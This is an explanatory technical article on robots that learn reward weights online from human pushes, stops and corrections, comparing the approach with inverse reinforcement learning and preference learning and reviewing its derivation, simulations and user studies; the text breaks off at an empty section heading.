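# Online learning of reward weights from human interventions in robotics, compared with inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning

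## Robot objectives, reward weights and human interventions

Online learning of reward weights from human interventions is a family of methods for robots that plan their motion by maximising a weighted sum of measurable quantities. A person who dislikes the resulting motion pushes the arm, takes over the controls or stops the machine. The robot treats the intervention as evidence that its weights are wrong and changes them while the task is still running. The methods grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone wants from examples of their behaviour, and overlap with preference learning, which uses people's choices between options.

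The usual example comes from *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a 2017 conference paper by Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues. A robot arm is moving someone's coffee mug from a cabinet to a table. It carries the mug high above the table. The person sees that the mug would break if it slipped and pushes the end of the arm down. A conventional compliant robot yields to the push but returns to its original height when the person lets go. A robot that learns from the push keeps the mug low for the rest of the trip.

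### From weights to motion

The state x of a robot is its position and velocity; for an arm with seven joints, that means seven angles and seven speeds. A trajectory ξ is a sequence of states from the start of the task to its end. A feature φ is a measurable property of behaviour, such as the cup's height above the table or its tilt. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, the longer journal account of the same work, scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1, so that heights and angles can go into one sum. The reward weights θ are a list of numbers, one per feature. Adding up the features along a trajectory gives its feature count Φ(ξ), and the reward of the trajectory is

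R(ξ; θ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + … + θ_NΦ_N(ξ).

If the weight on height is negative, lower paths get a higher reward. (Sign conventions vary between papers. In their 2017 experiment, Bajcsy and colleagues treated the same expression as a cost to minimise.) The full reward also includes a term, −λ‖u_H‖², that penalises the force u_H the human applies, because the person would rather not push at all.

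The human's true weights are θ*, which the robot cannot observe directly, and the robot's current estimate of them is θ̂. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the designer has already supplied the right features, so only the weights are unknown.

A trajectory optimiser turns θ̂ into motion by searching for the planned trajectory ξ_R, the path with the highest θ̂ · Φ(ξ). A typical optimiser starts with a crude path, such as a straight line from cabinet to table, tries small shifts of the points along it, keeps those that raise the total, and stops when no small shift raises it further. If the weight on height is zero, lowering the mug does not in itself raise the total. If the weight is negative, the optimiser moves the path down towards the table until going lower would lower the total through another feature, such as clearance from a laptop, by more than it raises it through height. Doubling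 every weight does not change which path has the highest total, so the motion depends on the proportions among the weights and not on their overall size.

### Impedance control

The robot that yields and then returns is using impedance control, which Hogan, in *Impedance Control*, set out in 1985. His proposal was to command the arm's motion in the ordinary way and, in addition, to give the arm a "disturbance response" for deviations from that motion. In the form that Bajcsy and colleagues use, the arm obeys

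M(q̈ − q̈_R) + B(q̇ − q̇_R) + K(q − q_R) = u_H,

where q is the arm's actual position, q_R the planned one, and dots mark velocity and acceleration. M, B and K are the inertia, damping and stiffness that the designer wants the person to feel. In effect a spring and a shock absorber connect the arm to its planned path. Suppose the stiffness is 200 newtons per metre. A steady downward push of 20 newtons then holds the mug 10 centimetres below its path, and when the push ends the spring pulls it back up.

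That equation takes the plan, q_R, as given, and the human's force only determines how far the arm deviates from it. Hogan explicitly described a high-level supervisor that issues commands and does not use sensor readings to change them during a movement. This is sensible for the jobs he had in mind, such as drilling and grinding, because a workpiece's resistance does not indicate whether the plan is right, whereas a person's push can.

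A robot can also handle contact by rejecting the force and holding its course, going limp so that the person can steer it, stopping, or re-timing its path. Losey and colleagues point out that in all of these cases the robot returns to its planned trajectory when the contact ends. That trajectory was the best one under θ̂, so returning to it amounts to keeping θ̂, and the person has to keep pushing for as long as the task lasts.

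The robots in both papers track their paths by impedance control even while they learn, and with the weight updates switched off, the method reduces to impedance control alone. This makes impedance control a clean baseline for experiments, because the learning robot and the baseline robot differ only in whether they update θ̂.

### What different interventions convey

An intervention is any human act that interrupts or alters the robot's behaviour during execution. Some interventions are also corrections, which show at least part of what the robot should do instead.

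A push directly shows only a force at one point and one moment. Bajcsy and colleagues infer a full trajectory from it by spreading the deformation smoothly along the planned path while keeping the endpoints fixed. The result is the intended trajectory ξ_H, the path the robot assumes the person wants. Subtracting the feature counts of the planned path ξ_R from those of ξ_H gives the feature difference ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), and the update rule changes the weights in proportion to it. However, a push rarely changes only one feature. In an example from *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026), someone drags a robot arm away from a laptop, which also moves the arm away from the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. The person could have meant any of these changes.

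A learner can also infer only a direction from a push, such as that lower is better than the current position, and not how much lower. A joystick nudge or a tap on an arrow key may carry no more information than that. The learner gives up information about size, but it no longer has to rely on an intended trajectory whose shape depends partly on the designer's choice of how deformations spread.

In a takeover, the person drives the robot for a while, by hand or by remote control, and so supplies a stretch of behaviour. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, warns against treating that stretch as a demonstration of how the task should go, because the person may only be recovering acceptably from wherever the robot had got to, and might have done something quite different if they had been in control from the start. Corrections can also be wrong. In the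 simulation study in *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote control supervised robots during training. Measured against a reference solution, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections.

A person who presses an emergency stop doesn't show the robot what to do instead. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat the stop as a choice between the trajectory the robot was about to complete and one in which it follows the same path up to the stop, then stays frozen for the remaining time. The robot learns that the frozen trajectory is better, but this single inequality doesn't identify which feature of the abandoned path was at fault.

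A spoken correction such as "Avoid the rug" is consistent with every path that stays off the rug, and a learner that interprets it literally treats all of those paths as equally good. Jeon and colleagues show where this literal interpretation fails. "Do not go into the water" is consistent with the robot never moving, but a person who wanted that would have said so. The learner therefore also has to consider what the speaker chose not to say.

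Doing nothing is also evidence of what a person wants. If they could have stopped the robot and didn't, the planned trajectory was presumably tolerable. Wang separates the decisions to allow, interrupt and modify the robot's behaviour, and links them to behaviour that the person finds acceptable, undesirable and desirable, respectively. Allowing is the weakest evidence of the three, because the person may not have been paying attention. Jeon and colleagues add that the kind of intervention is itself a choice. A person who hits the off switch has also decided against pushing the robot, which suggests that a push would not have been enough.

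Ngui and colleagues recently proposed replaying a fixed robot motion while the person edits the scene, for instance by moving the laptop, until the motion becomes acceptable. Because the motion features stay constant, only the moved object can explain the edit. The researchers generated the edits in their experiments themselves, and it is not yet known how ordinary users would choose between moving the arm and moving the laptop.

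### When the learning happens

A robot can use a correction at three different times. In an online update, θ̂ changes during the task and the optimiser replans the rest of it. If a person pushes the mug down halfway across the room, the update changes how the robot carries it the rest of the way.

Learning between repetitions is slower because the robot finishes the current attempt before it uses the person's correction to improve the next one. Several systems that Losey and colleagues cite as most similar to theirs learn this way. In batch learning, the robot infers the new reward from a stored set of demonstrations before acting on it.

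Online learning from interventions, inverse reinforcement learning and preference learning can use nearly identical arithmetic, but they differ in the time available and the consequences of a mistake. An online learner has between milliseconds and about a second to respond, which rules out most exact inference. It also acts on a bad update immediately, next to the person whose intervention caused it, though that person can see the result and push again. Batch learning allows time to weigh all the data together, but nobody is there to object while the computation runs.

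### Learning a reward and learning a policy

A robot can learn a policy, a direct mapping from situations to actions, from interventions without estimating a reward for the task. Much current work on manipulation takes this approach, and *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several such systems. Sirius uses takeovers both as labels for the right action and as evidence of how far the human trusts the robot. RLIF ignores what the person did and treats the onset of the intervention as a negative reward, so it does not need the human's actions to be near-optimal. That reward is a training signal for the policy, not an estimate of what the person values. According to *OHP-RL* (2026), when a robot only imitates the interventions, its performance is limited by the quality and coverage of the intervention data.

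The argument for learning a reward instead is that it transfers to new situations. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* quotes Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, two founders of inverse reinforcement learning, calling the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Suppose the arm has to carry the mug over two tables, and the person pushes the mug down over the first. A policy trained on that push might not lower the mug over the second table, and neither might a method that only bends the stored path. A robot that updates its reward weight on height above the table will replan with the new weight everywhere, so it lowers the mug over the second table without another push. Losey and colleagues give this as their reason for learning a reward rather than adjusting the trajectory directly.

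Mistakes in a learned reward also generalise to new situations. If the person pushed the mug down only to get it under a lamp, the robot will now carry it low over both tables. A learned reward also needs features that can represent what the correction was meant to teach and an optimiser fast enough to use it, neither of which a policy strictly requires.

### Three ideas from neighbouring fields

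Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as inferring a reward function that explains an expert's demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function and looks for good behaviour. When the reward is a weighted sum, IRL means finding weights θ under which the demonstrated trajectories score well against the alternatives.

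In a preference comparison, the person sees two behaviours and says which is better, without having to perform either. Jeon and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum, each answer divides the space of possible weights with a flat boundary and rules out one side. The answer gives no information about anything the two behaviours have in common. If both reach the goal, for example, the choice between them doesn't show how much the goal matters.

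Both methods need some account of how people choose, and the usual one is Boltzmann-rational choice. The person picks an option c from a choice set C with probability

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that the option leads to and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply the person favours better options. Take two options whose rewards differ by 1. At β = 0 the person picks the better one half the time, at β = 1 about 73 per cent of the time, and at β = 5 more than 99 per cent. With only two options the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model of preference learning. Jeon and colleagues argue that demonstrations, comparisons, pushes, stops and speech all fit this one formula, with a different choice set for each. For a comparison the choice set is in plain view. For a push the learner has to guess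 it, and a wrong guess can lead to a worse estimate of the reward. Whether people choose in anything like this way is a separate dispute.

### From inverse optimal control to physical interaction

The older name for the inverse problem is inverse optimal control, which means finding the objective for which a given controller is optimal. Losey and colleagues treat this name and inverse reinforcement learning as synonyms, and cite work by Rudolf Kalman from 1964. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step decisions, and characterised all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumed a reward that is a linear combination of known features, the form that the mug-carrying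 robot still uses. Its algorithm may never recover the expert's true reward, but it produces behaviour that earns nearly as much of that reward as the expert's does.

These methods did not yet account for imperfect teachers. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir replaced the single best reward function with a probability distribution over reward functions. A year later, in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart and colleagues modeled noisy demonstrations probabilistically and applied the model to driving data. In parallel, other methods learned from corrections. Maximum margin planning (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) and coactive learning (applied to manipulation by Jain and colleagues in 2015) both updated a robot's weights after a person had improved its trajectory, to improve the next attempt.

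The formula that Bajcsy and colleagues derived in 2017 closely matches both of these earlier rules, as they acknowledged. They derived it differently, by treating the force of a person's hand on the robot's arm as an observation of that person's hidden reward weights. Impedance control had treated this force as a disturbance since 1985. They also applied the formula during the task, before the mug reached the table.

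## How a single push changes the reward weights

Bajcsy and colleagues presented their method in November 2017 at the first Conference on Robot Learning. Its central rule multiplies the feature difference ΔΦ by a step size α and adds the result to the current weights. They derived this rule from a formal model of the interaction between the person and the robot, using a series of approximations. A few of those approximations affect how the robot behaves when someone pushes it.

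### The push as an observation

Bajcsy and colleagues model the encounter as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a step-by-step decision problem in which the decision-maker cannot see part of the state. The decision-maker receives observations that depend on the hidden part and keeps a belief, a probability distribution over what the hidden part might be.

Here the state is the pair (x, θ). The robot can measure x, but only the person knows θ, which stays constant during the task. The robot's actions are the torques u_R at its joints, and the observations are the torques u_H that the person's hand adds. The sum of the two moves the arm. The reward is the weighted sum of features minus the penalty on human effort. If the robot knew θ, it would have an ordinary planning problem and would not need the person's corrections.

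To learn anything from u_H, the robot needs a model of how a person with weights θ would push. Bajcsy and colleagues use

P(u_H | x, u_R; θ) = exp(Q(x, u_R + u_H; θ)) / ∫ exp(Q(x, u_R + ũ; θ)) dũ,

where Q(x, u; θ) is the total reward, under θ, of applying torque u now and behaving optimally from the next moment on. This is Boltzmann-rational choice with β fixed at 1 and every possible push ũ in the choice set. Losey and colleagues point out that treating pushes as random disturbances amounts to putting a uniform distribution in place of this formula. Every push is then equally likely whatever θ is, so it carries no information about θ.

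Q rests on the odd assumption that the robot will behave optimally after the push, as if it had already learned θ. A person who really expected this would only need to correct the robot's current action. Losey and colleagues mention a more general formulation, a cooperative game in which the person also plans around how the robot learns, but they do not try to solve it.

Losey and colleagues do not solve the POMDP either. For a seven-joint arm, the state contains 14 continuous variables for position and velocity, plus one for each weight. They cite a 2017 solver that was too slow for online updates even on a toy problem with a four-dimensional state, where it could not find exact solutions within one second.

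### Approximations that make it fast enough

Bajcsy and colleagues first replace the POMDP with a QMDP, an approximation that assumes the hidden part of the state will become visible at the next time step. This separates choosing an action from learning θ. The robot can choose its action by averaging Q over its current belief about θ, and update that belief with Bayes' rule whenever someone pushes it.

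A QMDP robot never acts just to gather information. A robot that solved the full POMDP might dip the mug a little to see whether the person objects, but a QMDP robot has no reason to do this because it assumes it is about to get that information anyway. It also plans as if it were alone and never counts on a future push to move it. Losey and colleagues consider this desirable because they don't want a robot that relies on people to do its work.

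The next approximation replaces the belief with θ̂, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, which is the most probable θ given the pushes so far and a prior. This saves much computation, but the robot can no longer distinguish a well-supported estimate from a poorly supported one. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) object that the most likely estimate in much of the corrections literature, including their own earlier work, might still not be very likely.

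Even for one value of θ, Q is hard to compute because it requires the best behaviour from every state the arm might reach. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore have the robot plan a single trajectory ξ_R, rather than a policy, and track it with impedance control. To learn from a push, the robot likewise works out which whole trajectory the torque pointed to and evaluates that trajectory instead of the torque.

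### From a force to an intended trajectory

The robot reconstructs the intended trajectory with the formula

ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U_H.

U_H lists the human's force at each time step of the trajectory, which is u_H at the current step and zero at all others. The matrix A determines how far the disturbance spreads to neighbouring points, and the positive number μ sets its size.

The formula comes out of a trade-off. Write V for the deformation ξ_H − ξ_R, and choose the V that minimises

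(1/2μ) VᵀAV − VᵀU_H.

The first part penalises distortion of the path, as measured by A, and the second part favours moving the path in the direction of the push. Setting the derivative to zero gives AV = μU_H, the formula above.

The matrix A determines how a push on one waypoint moves the others. Suppose a path has five movable waypoints between fixed endpoints, and a person pushes the middle one. If A is the identity matrix, only that waypoint moves, and the path gets a spike. If A instead penalises differences between neighbouring displacements (a velocity norm), the five waypoints move in the proportions 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1, 0.5, which produces a triangular deformation over the whole path. A norm based on acceleration rounds off the peak. Bajcsy and colleagues used an acceleration norm in 2017, while the journal account gives a velocity norm.

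The idea came from Losey and O'Malley's *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017). Their distortion measure penalised jerk, the rate of change of acceleration, because people's own reaching movements have little of it. They also predicted that the person would keep pushing with the same force along the whole deformed segment, whereas Bajcsy and colleagues count only the force at the current instant. The largest difference is that the 2017 method never uses the deformed path to estimate what the person values. The robot follows that path for a fixed time and then rejoins its original route.

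Losey and O'Malley describe μ as adjusting the balance between human and robot. With a large μ, a light touch changes the path a lot, and with μ near zero, the path hardly changes. In the learning method, μ also affects the weights, because a larger deformation means a larger feature difference. For small pushes, doubling μ has about the same effect on the weights as doubling α. The designer sets both μ and α by hand.

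### From the intended trajectory to new weights

With ξ_H standing in for the push, the observation model becomes

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) = exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²) / Z(θ),

where the normaliser Z(θ) is the integral of the same exponential over every trajectory the person could have asked for. The person wants a better trajectory, but moving the robot further from its plan takes more effort, and the λ term charges for that. Without it, the model would predict that people always push the arm all the way to their ideal path.

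Z(θ) is the obstacle, because nobody can integrate over all trajectories while the arm is moving. Bajcsy and colleagues use Laplace's method, which replaces the exponent with a quadratic fitted at one point. The exponential of a quadratic is a Gaussian, and its integral has a known formula. They fit the quadratic at ξ_R and obtain

P(ξ_H | ξ_R; θ) ≈ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_H) − θ·Φ(ξ_R) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²).

They then add a Gaussian prior centred on the robot's initial weights θ̂⁰, with variance α, and assume that the pushes are independent of one another once θ is given. The MAP estimate after several pushes is the θ that maximises

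θ·(sum of all ΔΦ so far) − ‖θ − θ̂⁰‖² / 2α.

The effort penalty has disappeared, since it does not contain θ. Setting the derivative to zero gives θ̂ = θ̂⁰ + α × (sum of all ΔΦ so far). The robot can compute this one push at a time, without storing anything:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + αΔΦ.

If the intended trajectory scores higher on a feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up, in proportion to the difference. The step size α turns out to be the variance of the prior, so a designer who chooses a large α is declaring that the initial weights may be far off. Losey and colleagues call this the all-at-once update, because it changes the weight of every feature the push altered, whether or not the person meant to alter it. (They also test a version that changes a single weight per push.)

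After the update, the robot replans, and the cycle repeats at the next time step. Losey and colleagues replan the whole path from start to goal, although planning only from the arm's current position would be quicker. If the plan always started where the person had just pushed the arm, there would be no spring-like force pulling the arm back toward the plan, and the person would feel no resistance. They then couldn't tell by touch what path the robot had planned, or whether it needed another push.

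### A running example

Suppose the mug-carrying robot learns the weights of two features, closeness to the table and closeness to the person. The person wants the mug kept low and doesn't mind how near it passes to them, so θ* = (0.5, 0). The robot starts with θ̂ = (0, 0). Both weight vectors come from one of the simulations by Losey and colleagues, which also includes path length as a feature with a fixed weight. The feature counts below are invented round numbers.

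The planned path has Φ(ξ_R) = (0.2, 0.3). The person pushes the arm down, and the deformation formula gives an intended path with Φ(ξ_H) = (0.6, 0.4). The push has lowered the mug a good deal and has also dragged it slightly towards the person. With α = 0.5,

ΔΦ = (0.4, 0.1), so θ̂ = (0, 0) + 0.5 × (0.4, 0.1) = (0.2, 0.05).

The third path, the close path, runs low over the table and right beside the person, with Φ = (0.8, 0.9). All three paths are equally long, so length does not affect the choice between them.

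| Path | Φ | Reward at θ̂ = (0, 0) | Reward at θ̂ = (0.2, 0.05) | Reward at θ* = (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned | (0.2, 0.3) | 0 | 0.055 | 0.10 |
| Intended | (0.6, 0.4) | 0 | 0.140 | 0.30 |
| Close | (0.8, 0.9) | 0 | 0.205 | 0.40 |

Before the push, the three paths tie, and the optimiser happens to have settled on the planned one. After the push, the close path is the best of the three, so the robot will take it if the optimiser finds it, even though the person only pushed as far as the intended path. This outcome is better for this person, because the regret measured by θ* is 0.3 on the planned path, 0.1 on the intended path and zero on the close path.

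The weight of 0.05 on closeness to the person is still wrong. The person's true weight is zero, and the robot learned a positive one because the push was slightly crooked. The error does no harm among these three paths, but it would wherever the robot had to give up some closeness to the table to get nearer to the person.

### What the derivation leaves out

The step from Z(θ) to the simple approximation deserves a closer look, because it drops two terms that depend on θ. Carried through in full, Laplace's method gives

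log Z(θ) ≈ θ·Φ(ξ_R) + ½ gᵀM⁻¹g − ½ log det M + constant.

Here g is the slope of the reward θ·Φ at the planned path, or how quickly the reward changes as the path moves. M is 2λI minus the matrix of second derivatives of θ·Φ at the same point, so it combines the effort penalty with the curvature of the reward. Bajcsy and colleagues keep only θ·Φ(ξ_R).

The earlier *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) also applies Laplace's method to a trajectory likelihood, but fits the quadratic at the demonstrated path instead of the planned one. Its formula keeps both the slope term and the log-determinant, and favours rewards under which the demonstrated path lies close to a steep peak. But the method runs offline, with an iterative optimiser that recomputes both terms for each candidate reward.

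There is a partial defence of dropping the slope term. The planned path is the best one under θ̂, so at θ = θ̂ the slope g is zero, and for nearby values of θ the term is tiny. The trouble is that estimating θ means comparing θ̂ with other values, and for those the slope is not zero. If the person cared enormously about height, the planned path would be terrible in their eyes and they should have pushed much harder than they did. The slope term is what makes extreme weights improbable after a gentle push, and the online rule has lost it. (The log-determinant matters less in simple cases. If the features change linearly as the path moves, M is constant and the term has no effect on the estimate.)

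In one dimension the arithmetic is easy to follow. Keep only closeness to the table from the running example, suppose that it rises one-for-one as the person pushes the mug down, and set λ = 0.5. The quadratic fit is then exact. For a push that raises closeness by 0.4, the log-likelihood of a weight θ, apart from a constant, is

0.4θ − 0.5θ² with the slope term, and 0.4θ without it.

The first expression peaks at θ = 0.4, because a person with a larger weight would have pushed further. The second keeps increasing with θ, so maximizing it alone would give an infinite weight on keeping the mug low after one gentle push. Only the prior keeps the estimate finite, at 0.2 when α = 0.5.

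If the robot receives the same push ten times against the same planned path, the estimate with the slope term and the same prior rises to about 0.33, and further repetitions can never raise it above 0.4. The online rule adds 0.2 each time and reaches 2.0, four times the person's true weight. Because the weight on path length stays fixed, the robot would then accept a longer detour to keep the mug low than the person would want.

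The step αΔΦ is therefore the same size however well θ̂ already explains the push. The current weights affect it only through the robot's planned path. If θ̂ were equal to θ* and someone bumped the arm, the weights would still move by the full αΔΦ. Learning stops when the person stops pushing, or when a push changes none of the features.

The independence assumption makes this worse. The robot updates the weights at every time step while someone is touching it and treats each reading as new evidence, even though a person who pushes for half a second is expressing one opinion. Unless replanning changes the feature difference in the meantime, holding the push twice as long moves the weights about twice as far. Losey and O'Malley had solved the equivalent problem in their deformation method by scaling each deformation by the time between waypoints, so that the result would not depend on how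 often the robot updated its path. The weight update has no such factor, so α has to account for the update rate. Losey and colleagues note that Li and colleagues extended the approach in 2021 to corrections that depend on one another.

The rule can still be used. In normal operation the plan changes after the first push, the person sees the mug go down, and they let go well before the tenth push. But the derivation justifies the direction of the step much better than its length. The length depends on α and μ, which the designer has to tune, and on the person, who has to judge when to stop.

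### Testing the approximations in simulation

In simulations added to their journal article, Losey and colleagues measured how much some of the approximations worsen the results. A point robot carries a cup across a two-dimensional world. Its initial reward depends only on path length, so it plans a straight line, but the simulated person wants the cup nearer the table.

The online rule was compared with a QMDP solution that keeps a belief over θ. Limiting θ to two values, 0 and 1, made the QMDP computable, and the robot started with a 10 per cent belief in the correct value, 1. When the simulated person chose pushes according to the observation model, the normalised regret was 0.55 for the QMDP and 0.62 for the online rule. Another test used a person who ignored the model and guided the robot back to the desired path whenever it strayed too far. The QMDP again learned faster and ended with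 less regret, partly because the person had to correct it at one fewer time step. Impedance control without learning did much worse than either method.

Losey and colleagues call the difference between the two learners negligible compared with the gap between either learner and impedance control. That seems fair for this task, although a regret of 0.62 is about 13 per cent higher than 0.55. The test is also easy, with one unknown weight that has two possible values. The researchers chose α so that the online rule's first estimate would match the QMDP's belief after the first push, so the test doesn't examine the choice of step length, where the derivation is weakest. And because the benchmark is a QMDP, the comparison cannot show what the robot loses by never experimenting.

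A separate simulation asked whether learning weights is worth the trouble at all, given that the robot could just follow the deformed path. The task was to keep the cup from passing over a laptop. Both robots computed deformations with the same formula. One adopted the deformed path as its own, so each correction fixed a stretch of the route and left the rest for later corrections. The other used the deformation to update the weight on the laptop feature and then replanned everything. After four corrections the learning robot avoided the laptop and followed the person's preferred path unaided, while the deforming robot needed more corrections and more human effort. (One sentence in the journal account has the effort the other way round, but the plotted results and the stated conclusion both favour learning, so it looks like a slip.)

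### Learning against impedance control, with people

The first user study appeared in the 2017 paper and again in the journal account. Ten members of the University of California, Berkeley community, five men and five women aged 18 to 34, worked with a JACO2, a seven-joint robot arm made by Kinova. All had technical backgrounds, and none had used this robot before.

Each participant worked with two versions of the robot. One learned from pushes and replanned, and the other used impedance control alone. The researchers balanced the order of the two across participants. After a practice task came three real ones, each lasting 15 seconds, in which the robot carried a cup and did something wrong:

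- it let the cup tilt, so that a full cup would spill;
- it carried the cup too high above the table;
- it carried the cup over a laptop.

Participants attempted each task twice with each version. Different people might have wanted different things from the robot, and the researchers could not measure anyone's real θ*, so they set the "true" objective themselves. They showed each participant the robot's original path and the desired path beforehand, and asked them to get the desired behaviour with as little intervention as possible.

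With the learning robot, people applied less force (F(1,116) = 86.29), spent less time in contact with the arm (F(1,116) = 75.52) and got a path with lower task cost (F(1,116) = 21.85), all with p < 0.0001. These F-values compare the difference between conditions with the scatter within them, so all three effects are large relative to the noise. The 116 degrees of freedom are a little worrying, though, because they suggest that the analysis treated the 120 trials (ten people, three tasks, two attempts and two robots) as nearly independent, even though each person contributed 12 of them.

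The survey does not have this problem, because its analysis counted people. Participants rated each robot on seven-point scales, where a higher number is better in every row:

| Rating | Impedance | Learning | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Took little effort to correct | 1.25 | 5.10 | < 0.0001 |
| Collaborated with me | 1.80 | 4.80 | < 0.0001 |
| Easy to anticipate its response | 4.90 | 4.70 | 0.82 |
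| Response was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 | 0.37 |

Bajcsy and colleagues predicted that people would find the learning robot more predictable, but participants did not. One remarked that after a hard enough push "it would seem to fall into another mode" and then do things correctly. The running example suggests that this can happen because a small change in the weights can make a quite different path the best one, and the arm then moves toward a path that nobody had guided it along. Participants also seemed to improve slightly on their second attempt with the impedance robot but not with the learning robot, though the effect of attempt number was not significant.

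The study shows that a real arm can sense a push, update its reward weights and replan fast enough to help the person holding it. The size of the learning robot's advantage is less surprising, because the impedance-controlled robot needs constant pushing, and nearly any robot that moves its plan in the right direction will save people effort. Moving in the right direction was also easy in this study, because the researchers gave the robot the one feature that mattered in each task, besides path length, and only that feature's weight was in doubt. A push could hardly teach the wrong thing as long as its overall direction was right. The study also didn't include a robot that deforms its path without learning, which would have been a stronger baseline.

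Because the objective was assigned, participants knew exactly which path they were supposed to produce, and they had just watched it. Someone at home with a vague feeling that the robot is too close to the laptop would probably push less consistently and might change their mind halfway. The measure of task cost also covered only the feature that needed fixing, so it would not have detected whether a push made other parts of the motion worse.

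### Work since 2017

Later researchers have changed most parts of the method, with replanning among the earliest. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Learning the Correct Robot Trajectory in Real-Time from Physical Human Interactions*, argue that replanning limits the approach to a few features and simple tasks, because finding a new optimal path in more complex settings takes longer than a second. They drop the reward function and let each push adjust the parameters of the trajectory directly, in under a millisecond. A push can move a few waypoints or reshape the whole path, depending on what the designer chooses as parameters. This choice matters, because methods that do not learn at all eventually did better when the type of parameterisation was badly wrong.

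Bobu and colleagues describe a method that keeps the uncertainty that the MAP estimate discards. It uses a Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements, to maintain both a best estimate of the weights and a measure of confidence in it. The robot then plans paths that use features whose weights it is confident about and avoid features whose weights are uncertain. In Bobu and colleagues' own method, the robot estimates β instead of using a fixed value, so it can discount pushes that no setting of its weights explains. Ngui and colleagues cite further successors that stabilise the online learning or combine corrections with demonstrations and preferences.

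The most recent papers keep less of the original method. Wang still assumes that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, but uses these pairs of paths to train a nonlinear value function. The training data are 876 corrections from 120 people, twelve times as many participants as in the Berkeley study. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) moves further from reward learning. It uses human corrections only to set the directions in which a robot may adjust an existing policy and the rough size of the adjustments. The robot then learns the adjustments by trial and error from a task reward that the corrections do not change.

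## Telling intended changes from accidental ones

The person in the running example only wanted the mug lower, but the push also left the robot with a weight of 0.05 on closeness to the person. The all-at-once rule multiplies the whole feature difference by α, so the 0.1 of sideways drift counts just like the 0.4 of lowering. This is unintended learning, a weight change caused by a part of the correction the human did not intend.

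An arm with many joints makes such accidents hard to avoid. Its features all depend on the same joint angles, and a push usually turns several joints at once. To lower the mug and change nothing else, the person would have to move the gripper straight down while stopping it from sliding in either horizontal direction or rotating about any of three axes. Losey and colleagues give the example of someone who brings a cup closer to the table and tilts it on the way. Bajcsy and colleagues wrote a 2018 paper about the problem, *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. In its abstract, which CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018) reprints, they observe that real users do not give optimal corrections. (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley.)

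Random errors would average out over many pushes, but habitual ones don't. If the person always drags the mug slightly inwards, ten pushes like the first give weights of (2.0, 0.5), so closeness to the person still counts a quarter as much as closeness to the table, as after one push.

Accidental changes can come from the robot as well as from the person's hand. The robot reconstructs a whole path from one push, which can alter stretches that the person never touched. In some tasks, the person also has to make one feature worse temporarily to fix another.

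### Changing one weight at a time

The 2018 remedy assumes that, at any instant, the person is trying to change a single feature. Someone who wanted to alter only weight i would ideally change the feature counts in the direction

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_R)/∂θ̂_i,

which is how the feature counts of the best path shift when weight i goes up a little. Losey and colleagues take the probability of seeing the feature difference ΔΦ, given that the person meant feature i, to be proportional to exp(|J_i · ΔΦ|). The robot picks the feature with the highest probability.

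Computing J_i would mean planning again with each weight slightly changed, which is too slow while someone is holding the arm. The researchers therefore assume that raising a weight mainly changes its own feature, so that J_i has a single non-zero entry. The robot then finds the feature that changed most and updates only that feature's weight, in the usual way. In the running example, 0.4 is larger than 0.1, so ΔΦ becomes (0.4, 0) and the new weights are (0.2, 0), without the accidental 0.05.

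Which feature changed most depends on how the designer scaled the features. If the designer had scaled closeness to the person over a range one fifth as wide, the same drift would have registered as 0.5. The robot would then have updated its weights to (0, 0.25) and learned only from the accidental change. Losey and colleagues normalise the features to have equal sensitivity for this reason, but a large accidental change can still outweigh a small intended one. The rule also ignores one of the changes when a person means to change two features at once. However, the robot chooses again at every time step, so it can still learn about several features in turn from one long push.

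Losey and colleagues first tested the rule on simulated people, using the task from which the running example takes its weights. When the simulated person guided the robot exactly, the two rules behaved identically. The researchers then added biased noise to the person's actions, which tended to pull the robot towards the person's body. Over 100 simulations, this person corrected the all-at-once robot during an average of 5.24 time steps and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56, about a third fewer. The all-at-once robot learned early on that closeness to the person mattered, and the person had to undo that with later corrections.

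### One feature at a time, with people

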